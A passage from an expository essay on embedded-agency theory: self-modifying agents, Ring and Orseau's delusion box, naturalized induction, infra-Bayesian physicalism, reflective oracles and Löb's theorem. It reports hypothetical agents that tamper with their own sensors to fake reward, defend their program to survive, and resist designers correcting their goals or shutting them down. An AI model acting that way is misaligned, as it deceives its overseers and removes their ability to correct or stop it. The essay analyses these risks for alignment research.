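The realistic agent refuses "return 1". Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by its original goals, at least in the situations it actually reaches. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved the weaker result that some optimal policy never modifies itself. The ignorant agent has such a policy too, but it also has optimal policies that do modify themselves. The newer theorem covers all of the realistic agent's optimal policies.

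The theorem assumes that the agent already knows what each rewrite would do, and working this out may be the hardest part. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) warn that a system with too much power to reason about its successors can become inconsistent and approve obviously bad changes, while one with too little cannot approve obviously good ones. The theorem also assumes that self-modification does not directly affect the agent's percepts. Everitt and colleagues consider this reasonable if the agent's internals are fairly intact, but a hot memory chip may not be intact.

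### Agents that deceive their own sensors

The realistic chess agent keeps its utility function, but it might still alter the chessboard program to report a win after every move. Ring and Orseau studied this kind of shortcut in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) by putting a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's sensors. With each action, the agent can also send the box a program that changes what the agent will observe.

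They considered four kinds of agent. An agent that seeks reward sets the box to report the maximum reward of 1. If its reward would otherwise average 0.6, their argument implies that it will use the box by the time it is about 71% sure the box exists (1/(2 − 0.6)). An agent with a goal defined by its observations makes the box show that it has reached the goal. An agent that seeks to predict its observations makes the box produce an easy sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge doesn't use the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has written itself.

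None of this requires the agent to know that it has a body or a program. The box is part of its environment, and the agent can discover what the box does by trial and error. Separate rules for rewriting code don't prevent an agent from using the box, and Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine could use it too.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's program. In one case, the program can only stay as it is or become a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to give it nothing. An intact reward-seeking agent can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step, while the simpleton gets 0. The agent therefore only has to keep its program intact to maximize its reward, and it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. They argue this for an ideal agent that already knows its environment, and they expect learning agents to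 end up behaving in much the same way.

An agent that knew about the box but not about threats to its program would still deceive itself, though without defending itself while doing so. Its ignorance would be a real advantage to the people in charge, who could switch it off much more easily, although it would still do no useful work.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, tried to remove the incentive for self-delusion. He noted that his concern for his dogs is about how they are, and that when he can't see them he relies on his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. He proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then calculate utility from the state of that model. If q is the model and z is a possible history of its internal states, the utility of a history h is

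u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Suppose the laboratory program's utility is 1 when a cabinet is cool and 0 when it is hot, and it currently thinks there is a 40% chance that the cabinet is cool. Turning on a fan would raise this to 90%. It could also fix the thermometer's display at 20°C. But its model would include the tampering, so the reading would no longer be evidence about the air and the probability would stay at 40%. It therefore turns on the fan, whereas a program rewarded for low readings would fix the display. (The figures are invented.)

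Hibbard supported the idea with two simple examples but did not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. Like Soares's diamond-making machine, the agent may fail to find in its learned model what it is meant to care about. In later work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues treated changes to the reward function and false inputs to it as separate problems. Their solutions likewise had the agent judge the future by its present reward function and base rewards on its beliefs about the world.

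Hibbard's next proposal, *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015), gave the agent more knowledge of itself. Its agents learn models of how they calculate future value, and Hibbard uses this framework to try to stop them from corrupting the source of their rewards.

### Whether good goals survive reflection

The realistic agent starts with a single, fixed utility function. Training may produce something much less tidy, such as a collection of impulses that happened to do well. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI may remove the good impulses when it starts to reflect on itself.

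The argument is that an AI has to use its present preferences to decide what preferences to have, as humans do. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, but people who reflect on what they want don't usually decide to spend all their time donating sperm or eggs. Similarly, an AI could fully understand what its developers intended it to be and still not want to become that.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect reflection to correct an AI's mistaken beliefs but not its strange goals, as with the AI that wanted only paperclips. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will find that keeping this goal leads to more of them, so it has no reason to change the goal.

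Yudkowsky and Soares use curiosity as an example of an impulse that an AI might remove. Curiosity is a rough guide to which information is worth having. An AI that became able to calculate this directly might delete the impulse, unless it had also come to value curiosity for its own sake. They think the same could happen to kindness.

Kindness seems to me a weaker example. An AI can replace curiosity with a calculation because both serve the same purpose. But if it cares about other people's welfare for its own sake, it has a reason to keep its kindness, because it can foresee that removing it would leave them worse off. The same reasoning that would lead an AI to keep the goal of making cheesecakes would also lead it to keep good goals. The danger is greater if training produces kind behaviour only as a means to something else, such as approval.

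Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people come to value things that were once only useful to them, such as a familiar drive to the shops. If AIs did this too, reflection might preserve more of what training gave them. They reply that AIs will probably relate to their own impulses very differently from how humans do, and that small early differences could have large effects. Their reply is a good reason not to assume that instilled values will survive, but it doesn't establish that most will be lost. A designer could also follow Christiano's suggestion and try to give the AI a wish to defer to people about its goals, although that wish would also have to survive reflection.

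Keeping the AI ignorant of itself would stop it from deleting its kindness on purpose, but to gain a little extra memory it could still overwrite the part of its program that makes it kind.

### Knowing about the hardware and planning around it

Most of the dangers in these examples do not depend on self-knowledge. The drifting predictor has no information about its own influence, the reward-seeking agent can discover the delusion box like any other object, and the ignorant agent damages itself because it leaves the damage out of its calculations. In these cases, knowing about the hardware would help reveal a danger that already existed.

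Suppose the designers of the chess agent find a mistake in its goals and want to replace them. The realistic agent, judging by its present goals, expects a total of 6 if it stays as it is and, say, 2 after the change, so it would give up anything worth less than 4 to prevent the correction. The ignorant agent expects 6 either way and would give up nothing. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that realistic agents will resist such changes. Realistic agents may also rewrite themselves to stop learning new goals, or to stop exploring when exploration lowers their expected score.

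But an agent can know about a correction without having a reason to resist it. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could have a world model that includes self-modification and still use the ignorant value function. The laboratory program could then identify its own faulty chip, distrust the calculations it made while the chip was hot and report the problem to a technician. When choosing what to do, it would still assume that its present policy would make every later decision, so it would have no reason to resist a technician who came to replace its goals, and no reason to run its own fan.

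The people in charge would then have to protect the machine themselves, for example with a fixed temperature limit. That seems better than trying to hide the hardware from the program, since it may be able to work out which machine it is running on from its error logs alone.

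## Can a world model contain the reasoner that holds it?

The laboratory program can work out from its error logs which machine it runs on only if its model of the laboratory includes the program itself. Naturalized induction, a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the problem of learning about a world that contains and computes the learner. The program has to connect the physics of the chip to the data it receives, using a model much smaller than the world.

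### Linking physics to experience

Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) illustrates the first difficulty with a toy agent, Cai, that sees patches of cyan, magenta and yellow in groups of four:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

Cai has to predict the next group. It assumes that it is the black tile at the centre of a 3 × 3 grid of white, grey and black tiles, and that each group shows the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. It can't see the corners. To make a prediction, Cai needs laws for how the tiles change and a bridge hypothesis about which shade produces which colour.

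Hypothesis A has a simple bridge, in which black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. Its physics is more complicated. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white tile and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B's only physical law is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. Its bridge adds the complication that a grey tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta.

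These rules give the following grids. The letters w, g and b stand for white, grey and black, and each grid starts with its top row.

| Group | Colours | Grid under A | Grid under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | www / wbg / bbb | www / wbg / bbb |
| 2 | CYYY | wwg / wbw / bbb | wwg / wbw / bbb |
| 3 | CYCM | wbw / wbg / bbb | wgw / wbg / bbb |
| 4 | CYYY | wwg / wbw / bbb | gwg / wbw / bbb |
| 5 | A predicts CYCM, B predicts CMCM | wbw / wbg / bbb | wgw / gbg / bbb |

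Both hypotheses fit all sixteen patches. They first disagree about the northern tile in the third group, which is black under A and grey under B. Cai sees cyan in either case, so it can't tell which hypothesis is right until the fifth group, when the western patch will be yellow if A is right and magenta if B is right.

Until then, Cai has to compare the combined complexity of each physics and its bridge. Bensinger warns against letting either part contain all the complexity. An agent that allowed arbitrarily complicated bridges could explain all its experience with a universe consisting of a single apricot, by linking each atom to a different experience. If it instead insisted on the simplest possible bridge, it would conclude that the world was made of objects shaped like its own mental states.

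The laboratory program faces Cai's choice when a stored temperature changes between morning and afternoon. Someone may have altered the file, which is a fact about the laboratory, or a memory cell may now give the wrong bit when the program reads it, which is a fact about the bridge. Designers could avoid the choice by building in a fixed bridge, but Bensinger objects that designers are not certain how the machine's data arise from physics. A fixed bridge is particularly risky if the hardware is likely to change.

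Bensinger also points out that an agent's data can include facts about its own workings, such as how much memory it is using. The laboratory program can use data of this kind to find its own machine. Suppose it can read the thermometers on ten machines and starts heavy calculations at random moments. Its own machine warms up in nine out of ten of these bursts, and each of the others does so by coincidence in two out of ten. If only machine 7 warms up in the first burst, this is 36 times as likely if the program runs on machine 7 as if it runs on any other given machine. The probability of machine 7 rises from 10% to 80%, and a second burst with the same result takes it above 99%. (The figures are invented.)

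This is ordinary learning about one's own hardware, but the designers made it easy by supplying ten candidates and a thermometer for each. An agent that started from fundamental physics would have to find a description that picks out its own computer from everything else in the universe and translates the computer's physical state into data. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, think this description is probably longer than the laws of physics.

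Solomonoff induction can work with a long bridge because its total penalty is limited. Kosoy and Appel reply that the penalty can be much larger for practical learners. In their example, an agent gets a reward only for entering the right password. If the password has 20 binary digits, trying the possibilities in turn takes about half a million attempts on average, and each extra digit doubles this.

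### A model smaller than its world

Cai's model of the world has a black tile where Cai is, but a black tile can't do Cai's calculations. Either those calculations happen outside the grid or the world is more complicated than Cai thinks. A more detailed model runs into the problem that the world includes the computer running the model, along with everything else.

Soares shows this precisely with a version of Solomonoff induction that has the same limits as AIXItl, l bits per program and t steps per turn. If l is 20 and t is 1,000, running all the programs takes up to a billion steps per turn. A program that simulates a world containing this predictor has to carry out those steps too, far more than the 1,000 allowed. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to every world that could contain it. Raising t doesn't help, because the predictor's own running time rises with it. Full Solomonoff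 induction avoids this problem only because it is larger than any world it predicts.

The argument applies to a predictor that simulates every step of each world it considers. A hypothesis can be much less detailed, just as a city map can show the building where it hangs without showing the map itself. The laboratory program's hypothesis about machine 7, for example, leaves out nearly everything that happens inside the machine, including the program's own reasoning.

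Even with a coarse hypothesis, the program still faces questions about calculations it doesn't have the resources to run. For example, it may need to predict whether tonight's scheduling job will finish before the room heats up. The code and the data determine the answer, but the program can only assign it a probability. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. In 2015, Soares thought that a version of Solomonoff induction that could reason under logical uncertainty might work for an embedded agent, but he knew of no satisfactory theory of such reasoning.

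In a footnote, Bensinger writes that an agent cannot represent itself completely, because that would lead to an infinite regress in which it represents itself representing itself, and so on. This is true of a complete picture of the agent's current state, since a machine whose memory is full of data it can't compress has no room for a second copy. But a program can have access to its own full source code, as Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem from 1938 shows.

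Let f be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and some data y. The theorem guarantees that there is a program e such that

e(y) = f(e, y)

so e does whatever f would do when given e's own text. To construct e, first write a program D that takes a text x and the data y. D puts together the text "run x with x as its first input" and applies f to this text and y. Now let e be the text "run D with D as its first input". When e runs on y, D receives its own text as x. The text that D puts together is then "run D with D as its first input", which is e, so the result is f(e, y). There is no regress, because e uses the same text once as instructions and once as data.

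The laboratory program could therefore inspect every line of its own code, but this wouldn't always let it predict its own actions. Suppose it tries to predict at noon whether it will start a heavy calculation at two o'clock. It could simulate itself, but if the simulated program also stops at noon to simulate itself, the process never ends.

No shortcut avoids this for every program. Suppose a routine P could read any program's text and data and always predict its yes-or-no answer in time for the program to use the prediction. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that passes its own text to P, waits for the prediction and then gives the opposite answer. P is wrong about this program, so P cannot exist. It follows that a program cannot in general simulate itself faster than it runs. Many programs are still easy to predict. If the laboratory program starts the calculation whenever more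 than 50 jobs are waiting, it only has to forecast the queue to predict its own decision.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive an agent's limits from its place in the world. Their worlds are like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells where each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Such a grid can carry out any computation, so it can contain an agent. The agent is a finite patch of cells, some holding its internal state and others serving as its input and output.

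Anything that affects the patch has to come through the cells around it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if those cells are also the agent's input, the agent is equivalent to a textbook agent interacting with a partly hidden environment. The boundary between agent and environment then follows from the world's layout and doesn't have to be assumed. A hot memory chip doesn't meet this condition, because heat reaches the program's memory without going through its sensors.

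They also prove that an agent's capacity is limited by the number of cells that hold its internal state. An agent with ten two-valued cells has 1,024 possible internal states, so if its input never changes, it must repeat a state within 1,024 steps, and from then on it loops. It could not, for example, count 2,000 identical signals and then do something new.

Lewandowski and colleagues argue that an agent in this position should keep learning instead of settling on a final model. They measure this by "interactivity", which is how much an agent's past behaviour reduces the length of the shortest program that produces its future behaviour:

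I = K(future) − K(future | past)

Interactivity can't be computed exactly, so it is estimated from how much an agent's prediction errors fall when it keeps learning. In the tests, the agent observed only its own actions. Deep linear networks maintained their interactivity and did better with more layers, but the performance of deep nonlinear networks collapsed.

They also conclude that an agent maximizing interactivity does worse if it stops learning. This is nearly true by definition, because the estimate measures the benefit of continued learning. The limit on capacity is more useful here. It rules out a complete model of the world, but an agent can still have a rough model that includes itself.

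### When the universe is running a program

A model that includes the agent also needs a way to identify the agent. Soares suggests that an algorithm might consider only worlds that "embed" it, since most possible worlds don't contain it. He points out that nobody has properly defined embedding.

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed space-time embedded intelligence, in which no boundary separates the agent from its environment. In the most extreme version, the agent is a string of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The machine computes these bits in the same way as all the others and can overwrite them. The best agent is the string of limited length with the highest expected utility under ρ, a probability distribution over what happens next.

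This formula can easily deal with the hot chip. If ρ includes the effects of heat, a program that tolerates bit flips will score higher than one that doesn't. But someone has to supply ρ, and Soares objects that it must already contain our beliefs about the environment, so the proposal explains little about how an agent could learn them. Wyeth and Hutter think the formula captures all the problems of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. It also limits the agent's length but not the computing power needed to find the best agent.

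Kosoy and Appel's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, gives a test for whether a universe is running a particular program. They want such a test partly because an AI whose hypotheses are about its own observations can take strange ideas seriously. If someone might throw a towel over its camera, the AI needs very few extra bits to add the hypothesis that a constant of physics will change whenever every pixel goes black. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis, because a towel covering one particular camera is very complicated to describe in terms of particles. Kosoy and Appel therefore want the agent to start with a description of the universe that gives it no special role, and then look for itself in that description.

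The theory's hypotheses cover both physics and computation. Let Φ be the set of possible physical histories and Γ a set of tables, each listing an output for every program under consideration. At most one table is correct, but the agent doesn't know which. A hypothesis Θ describes how the physical history depends on the table. For example, the number on a calculator's screen depends on the correct answer to the sum it is working out.

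A procedure called the bridge transform then adds a third element, α, a set of tables consistent with the same physical history. The correct table y must belong to α. If any other table in α replaces y while the physical history stays the same, Θ must still allow the combination. A universe is running a program if every table in α gives the same output for that program, because a different output would have required a different physical history.

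The case of a single program with two possible outputs is easier to follow. Let φ(0) and φ(1) be the probabilities of the various physical outcomes if the program outputs 0 or 1. The bridge transform then gives

P(not running) ≤ 1 − d(φ(0), φ(1))

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that φ(0) and φ(1) give to any event. Suppose a laboratory fan is on 90% of the time if the program outputs 1 and 20% of the time if it outputs 0. If the fan is the only thing the output affects, the distance is 0.7, so there is at least a 70% chance that the universe is running the program. If the output makes no difference to anything physical, the distance is 0 and the program may not be running at all.

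An agent can use this test to find itself, because Kleene's theorem gives it access to its own source code. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes an agent checking whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent imagines its code receiving a red room as input and deciding to raise its left hand, then deciding to raise its right hand instead. If the universe would look different in the two cases, the universe is running the agent's code on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room. The same test applies to every hypothesis, so the agent doesn't need to learn a separate bridge for each one.

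The theory has to leave some probabilities completely open, because with ordinary probabilities the bridge transform would imply that the universe is running more or less every program. Kosoy and Appel instead use sets of probability distributions, and their agents choose the policy with the best worst-case result across the set. Using sets also suits an agent that is smaller than its world and can't have a complete hypothesis about it.

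Some consequences of the theory are harder to accept. An agent cannot distinguish a thing from a simulation of it, because it cares only about which computations are running and what they output. The number of copies of a computation also makes no difference. Kosoy defends this by asking whether a computer that calculates every byte twice, to catch errors from cosmic rays, is running one copy of a program or two.

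The most disputed consequence is the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse for the agent. A more detailed description of the universe might always reveal further computations, so the agent can never be certain that a program isn't running. If it wanted to prevent a computation that amounted to someone suffering, nothing it did would improve the worst case, in which the computation was running anyway. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst possible outcome, and Kosoy and Appel note that this could make the agent harder to shut down. They themselves find the principle odd, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing.

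*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) removes the principle with a new bridge transform. The transform keeps the possibilities in which the universe runs as few computations as the hypothesis allows, so an agent can conclude that a program isn't running and can prefer it not to run. The drawback is that ruling something out can now add a new possibility. Suppose an agent knows nothing about physics or about a program with two possible outputs. Under the new transform, the agent concludes that the program isn't running. If it then rules out one of the outputs, it concludes that the program is running.

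Either version can represent the hot chip. If heat corrupts the program's commands, the fan might be on 60% of the time when the program outputs 1 and 50% when it outputs 0. The distance falls from 0.7 to 0.1, so the fan is much weaker evidence that the universe is running the program. But representing a fault is easier than learning about it. Ogren notes that learning and formal guarantees depend on assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory, which the hot chip violates. He also calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining hole in infra-Bayesian physicalism.

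Kosoy told Filan that the computing power such an agent needs depends on its prior. With a prior as broad as Solomonoff's, no computer could work out what the agent should do. A bounded version would be computable but would take an extremely large amount of computing power.

### Predicting oneself without contradiction

A physicalist agent treats its own output as not yet fixed while it compares what would follow from each choice. An agent that predicts its own actions, as joint AIXI does, must handle a program that obtains a prediction of its own action and then does the opposite. Any definite prediction of that action is wrong, but a probabilistic one can be correct.

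Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano used this idea in 2015 to define reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", even if M can consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it can answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. Even wins if the coins match, and Odd wins if they differ. Suppose each player asks the oracle whether the other shows heads more than half the time. Even shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no, and Odd does the reverse.

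If Even showed heads more than half the time, the oracle would have to tell Odd yes, and Odd would always show tails. The oracle would then have to tell Even no, so Even would never show heads, which is a contradiction. Assuming that Even shows heads less than half the time leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent result is that both players show heads exactly half the time, with the oracle answering each yes or no with equal probability. This is how game theorists recommend playing matching pennies.

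The oracle also randomizes its answers to the contrary program. If the program asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 0.3 and then does the opposite, the oracle answers no with probability 0.3, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The answers are consistent, but they give the program no information about what it will do on this occasion.

Reflective oracles remove an obstacle to including AIXI in its own world model. Ordinary AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so none of its hypotheses can contain an agent like itself. Reflective AIXI considers environments that can use a reflective oracle. Its own choices can be computed with the same oracle, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain reflective AIXI.

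An algorithm can produce a series of guesses at the oracle's answers that eventually stop changing, although nobody can tell in general when they have stopped. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI therefore has an algorithm that can be interrupted at any time for its current best guess. Researchers have not shown that ordinary AIXI has such an algorithm, and it may be harder to compute. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter consider it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

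Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Ordinary AIXI plans as though its later choices will be as good as its present one. Self-AIXI predicts what it will do later and picks the action that looks best given that prediction. If it had learned that it makes poor decisions on hot afternoons, it could take that into account when planning.

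The theory behind Self-AIXI assumes that the agent's set of possible policies includes an optimal one, which Wyeth and Hutter note reflective oracles can guarantee. The theory also assumes that the agent's policy and its environment are independent. Under that assumption, the laboratory program could learn about its own behaviour from errors in its commands, but those errors would not count as evidence that the room was hot.

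Embedded universal predictive intelligence, a framework Meulemans and colleagues published in November 2025, drops the assumption that the agent and its surroundings are independent. Like joint AIXI, it uses hypotheses that cover both together, so what the agent learns about one can be evidence about the other. Reflective oracles give it the hypotheses it needs for its predictions to converge on the truth.

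A preference for simple universes also leads such an agent to expect that other agents may resemble it. Suppose its program takes 1,000 bits to describe. Adding a second agent that runs the same program makes the description of the universe only a few bits longer, while adding one with an unrelated program of the same length takes another 1,000 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a prior of this kind, an agent's own policy always gives it some information about its environment. The laboratory program could use this to predict what a copy of itself on another machine will do. It could also treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, which raises the separate question of how it should make decisions.

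Meulemans and colleagues suggest their theory may help explain AI agents built on large pretrained models, which predict actions and observations with the same network. But the proofs depend on an oracle and a hypothesis class that includes every computable universe, while such a network is an ordinary computable program. A network trained on records of its own behaviour may learn to predict itself well, but the theorems don't guarantee this.

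### What would count as a solution

According to Soares, a solution to naturalized induction would have to specify which worlds could contain a given algorithm, how to score the algorithm's performance in each, and how much weight to give each world. The set of worlds would have to include the real one, even if present-day physics turns out to be wrong. Scoring is difficult because an embedded agent can change its own situation, and it is unclear whether the agent should get credit for building better sensors or making its surroundings easier to predict.

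Soares doesn't expect such a solution to be practical, or even computable. Someone building the laboratory program would find it more useful to have a guarantee for a program that has limited computing power, starts without a list of candidate machines, and depends on a chip that fails in the heat. After a known number of observations, that program should perform nearly as well as one that knew from the start which chip was its own and how it failed. None of these theories provides such a guarantee. The methods based on reflective oracles assume too much computing power, and infra-Bayesian physicalism has no general learning theory.

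The program doesn't need such a guarantee to find machine 7, because it can apply ordinary probability to the short list of possibilities its designers gave it. This is good evidence that facts about one's own hardware are ordinary facts, at least where someone has already built most of the bridge. It remains unclear whether a limited program could build the whole bridge itself.

Kosoy described to Filan what a simple guarantee might look like, though the 2021 work did not prove one. If an agent could learn from an experiment which universe it was in, with almost no loss, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start. Running heavy calculations to see which machine warms up is this kind of experiment, as long as the chip can tolerate the heat. If it can't, the experiment may corrupt the program's record of the result.

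## Can a reasoner trust its own proofs as it trusts an instrument?

The laboratory program can rely on a thermometer without knowing what it will read next, as long as it has good grounds for a general rule: if the thermometer shows 30°C, the air is at about 30°C. If the reliability of its own reasoning is an ordinary question, the program should be able to accept a similar rule about itself, that any statement it proves is true. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out for a program that accepts only what it can formally prove.

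### Löb's theorem

A formal system, such as Peano arithmetic for whole numbers, consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Every string of symbols can be assigned a number, so a statement about numbers can express that a proof exists. A system that covers arithmetic can therefore prove statements about its own proofs. Let □P stand for "this system has a proof of P". *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) states Löb's theorem for Peano arithmetic: if the system proves □P → P, it also proves P.

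Someone who trusts the system will accept □P → P for every P, but the system can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P. If P is 0 = 1, then □P → P means that the system never proves 0 = 1, and so is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as Kleene's theorem lets a program use its own text. Suppose the system proves □P → P. Let S be a sentence that the system can prove equivalent to □S → P, or "if S is provable, then P".

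1. If the system had a proof of S, it could derive □S → P. It could also derive □S, by checking the proof. Together these give P.
2. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P.
3. By assumption it proves □P → P, so it also proves □S → P.
4. That is equivalent to S, so the system has now proved S.
5. By checking that proof, it proves □S. With step 3, this gives P.

Adding the missing rule as an axiom doesn't help. *AI reflection problem* points out that if the rule covers the enlarged system's own proofs, the system can derive any statement. A rule that covers only the old system's proofs is safe to add if the old system is sound. The new system is then stronger and can prove that the old system's theorems are true, but it still can't prove that its own are.

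Sometimes a system can prove □P → P for a good reason. Levine's example is FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot can read its opponent's code, and it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof about the other. It is easy to prove that if a proof of their cooperation exists, they will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so they cooperate. The proof brings about their cooperation, whereas a proof that a cooling plan is safe has no effect on the racks.

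Real programs search only for proofs up to some maximum length, but the theorem still applies to them in a version that Andrew Critch proved for bounded proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a bounded version in a framework whose results a computer has checked. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of P can be than the proof of □P → P.

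### An agent that acts only on proofs

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modification. They modelled agents that approve building very similar agents with the same goals, which in turn approve building similar agents. They called these tiling agents, after the repeating pattern of floor tiles.

Yudkowsky explained the interest in proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that introduced the paper. An AI that rewrites itself many times must avoid adding a new risk of disaster with each rewrite. If each rewrite carries an independent risk of 1 in 1,000, the AI has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites and less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000. A proof removes the risk of this kind that remains after a test on sample problems, as long as the proof's axioms are true.

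Suppose the laboratory program controls the cooling. It runs a schedule s only if it has found a proof, in a formal system T, of the statement Safe(s), which means that no rack will exceed 85°C. It is now considering a successor that follows the same rule on a processor twice as fast. To approve the successor, it has to prove that

for every s, if the successor runs s, then Safe(s)

The AI can read its successor's code, so it can easily prove that if the successor runs s, then □Safe(s). To conclude Safe(s), it needs □Safe(s) → Safe(s) for every schedule s. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular schedule only if T also proves that the schedule is safe. If T proved it for all of them, T would prove that every schedule is safe, including one that turns off all the fans.

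The program might try to rule out the dangerous schedules one by one. Suppose T proves that turning off all the fans is unsafe. The program still can't show that its successor will never do it, because it would have to prove that T doesn't also prove it safe. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if T proves that there is a statement it can't prove, it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T can do that only if it is inconsistent.

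This difficulty is the Löbian obstacle, and it would arise even without the faster processor. The program would fail in the same way if it had to approve its own continued operation tomorrow by the same standard.

### A calculator in the storeroom

Suppose the program finds an unfamiliar machine in the storeroom. The machine searches for proofs in T and displays the theorems it finds. The display reads "Safe(12)", which means that schedule 12 is safe. If the machine also prints the proof, the program can check each line and needn't trust the machine. If the machine displays only the conclusion, the program has to reason from "T proves Safe(12)" to "Safe(12)", as it would from a thermometer reading to the temperature. Even if the program is certain that the machine works perfectly, it can't prove that step, by Löb's theorem, unless T already proves Safe(12).

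The program might have no difficulty if the machine used a weaker system. Standard set theory proves that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true, so a program that reasons in set theory can accept such theorems when a machine displays them, without seeing any proofs. A commenter on the 2013 post asked why ordinary calculators don't run into the obstacle. They avoid it for a similar reason. T can prove that the usual method of adding two numbers always gives their sum, so a program that reasons in T can trust a calculator that uses this method.

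So the obstacle comes from the strength of the other system, whether or not that system is part of the program. This partly supports Yudkowsky's principle, since a program would have no mathematical basis for using one rule for its successors and another for machines in storerooms. But the claim that the reliability of one's own reasoning is an ordinary question needs qualifying, because a program can't settle by proof whether its own proof system, or any other system of equal strength, is reliable.

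### Approving a successor without predicting it

The program could avoid the general rule if it could predict every schedule its successor would run and prove each one safe. But it would then have already done the successor's work, so there would be little point in building the successor.

Arbital's *Vingean reflection* defines the term as reasoning about an agent, possibly oneself, whose exact actions one can't predict. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Deep Blue's programmers didn't know what moves the chess computer would make against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it would try to win. An agent designing its successor likewise has to reason about all the actions the successor might take, without having a list of them.

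The problem also arises without self-modification. A chess player who decides to think for another minute expects the extra thoughts to improve the move, without yet knowing what they will be. The laboratory program makes the same sort of judgement whenever it spends more time on a calculation.

In a 2015 report, whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report*, Fallenstein and Soares argued that the usual theory of rational choice doesn't describe this well, because it has the agent calculate the expected utility of specific actions. They turned to formal proof because it was the best available model of abstract reasoning, but conceded that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

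### Successors that prove a little less

The simplest way around the obstacle uses a sequence of systems. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added rule that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same rule about T₁, and so on. A program using T₁₀ can approve a successor using T₉, which can approve one using T₈. After ten generations the successor uses T₀ and can't approve a successor of its own. Designers could start from T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, but each generation would still have to accept a weaker system than its predecessor's, even if it was more intelligent in every other way.

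An adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that was considering a grant to the institute, suggested this kind of solution in 2016. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that picking a big number helps in a sense but doesn't solve the underlying problem. The researchers wanted to know why good models of reasoning fail when they refer to themselves, and weren't planning to run agents like these. The adviser also suggested letting an agent improve one component at a time, but Soares wrote that the researchers had tried this and it didn't help.

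Parametric polymorphism lets every generation use the same system. It adds a symbol κ to T, standing for some whole number that the axioms don't specify, and a limited rule of trust for every statement φ about κ:

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1))

Suppose each program has to prove that its plan will keep the racks safe for κ hours, and the first program will hand over to a successor after one hour. The successor will act only on a proof that the racks will be safe for κ hours after the handover. From this, the rule lets the first program infer that they will be safe for κ − 1 hours after the handover. If the first program can also prove that the first hour is safe, it has proved safety for κ hours and can approve the successor. The successor can approve the next program in the same way, and the system never gets weaker.

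The rule is safe because it is true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the rule is trivially true. If the rule is true when κ is 5, then anything the system proves about κ is true of 5, which is all the rule requires when κ is 6. Someone outside the system can therefore conclude that the racks will be safe for any number of hours. The program can't draw this conclusion, because the rule always takes away one hour. The method also needs a goal that can be counted down like this, and many goals can't be.

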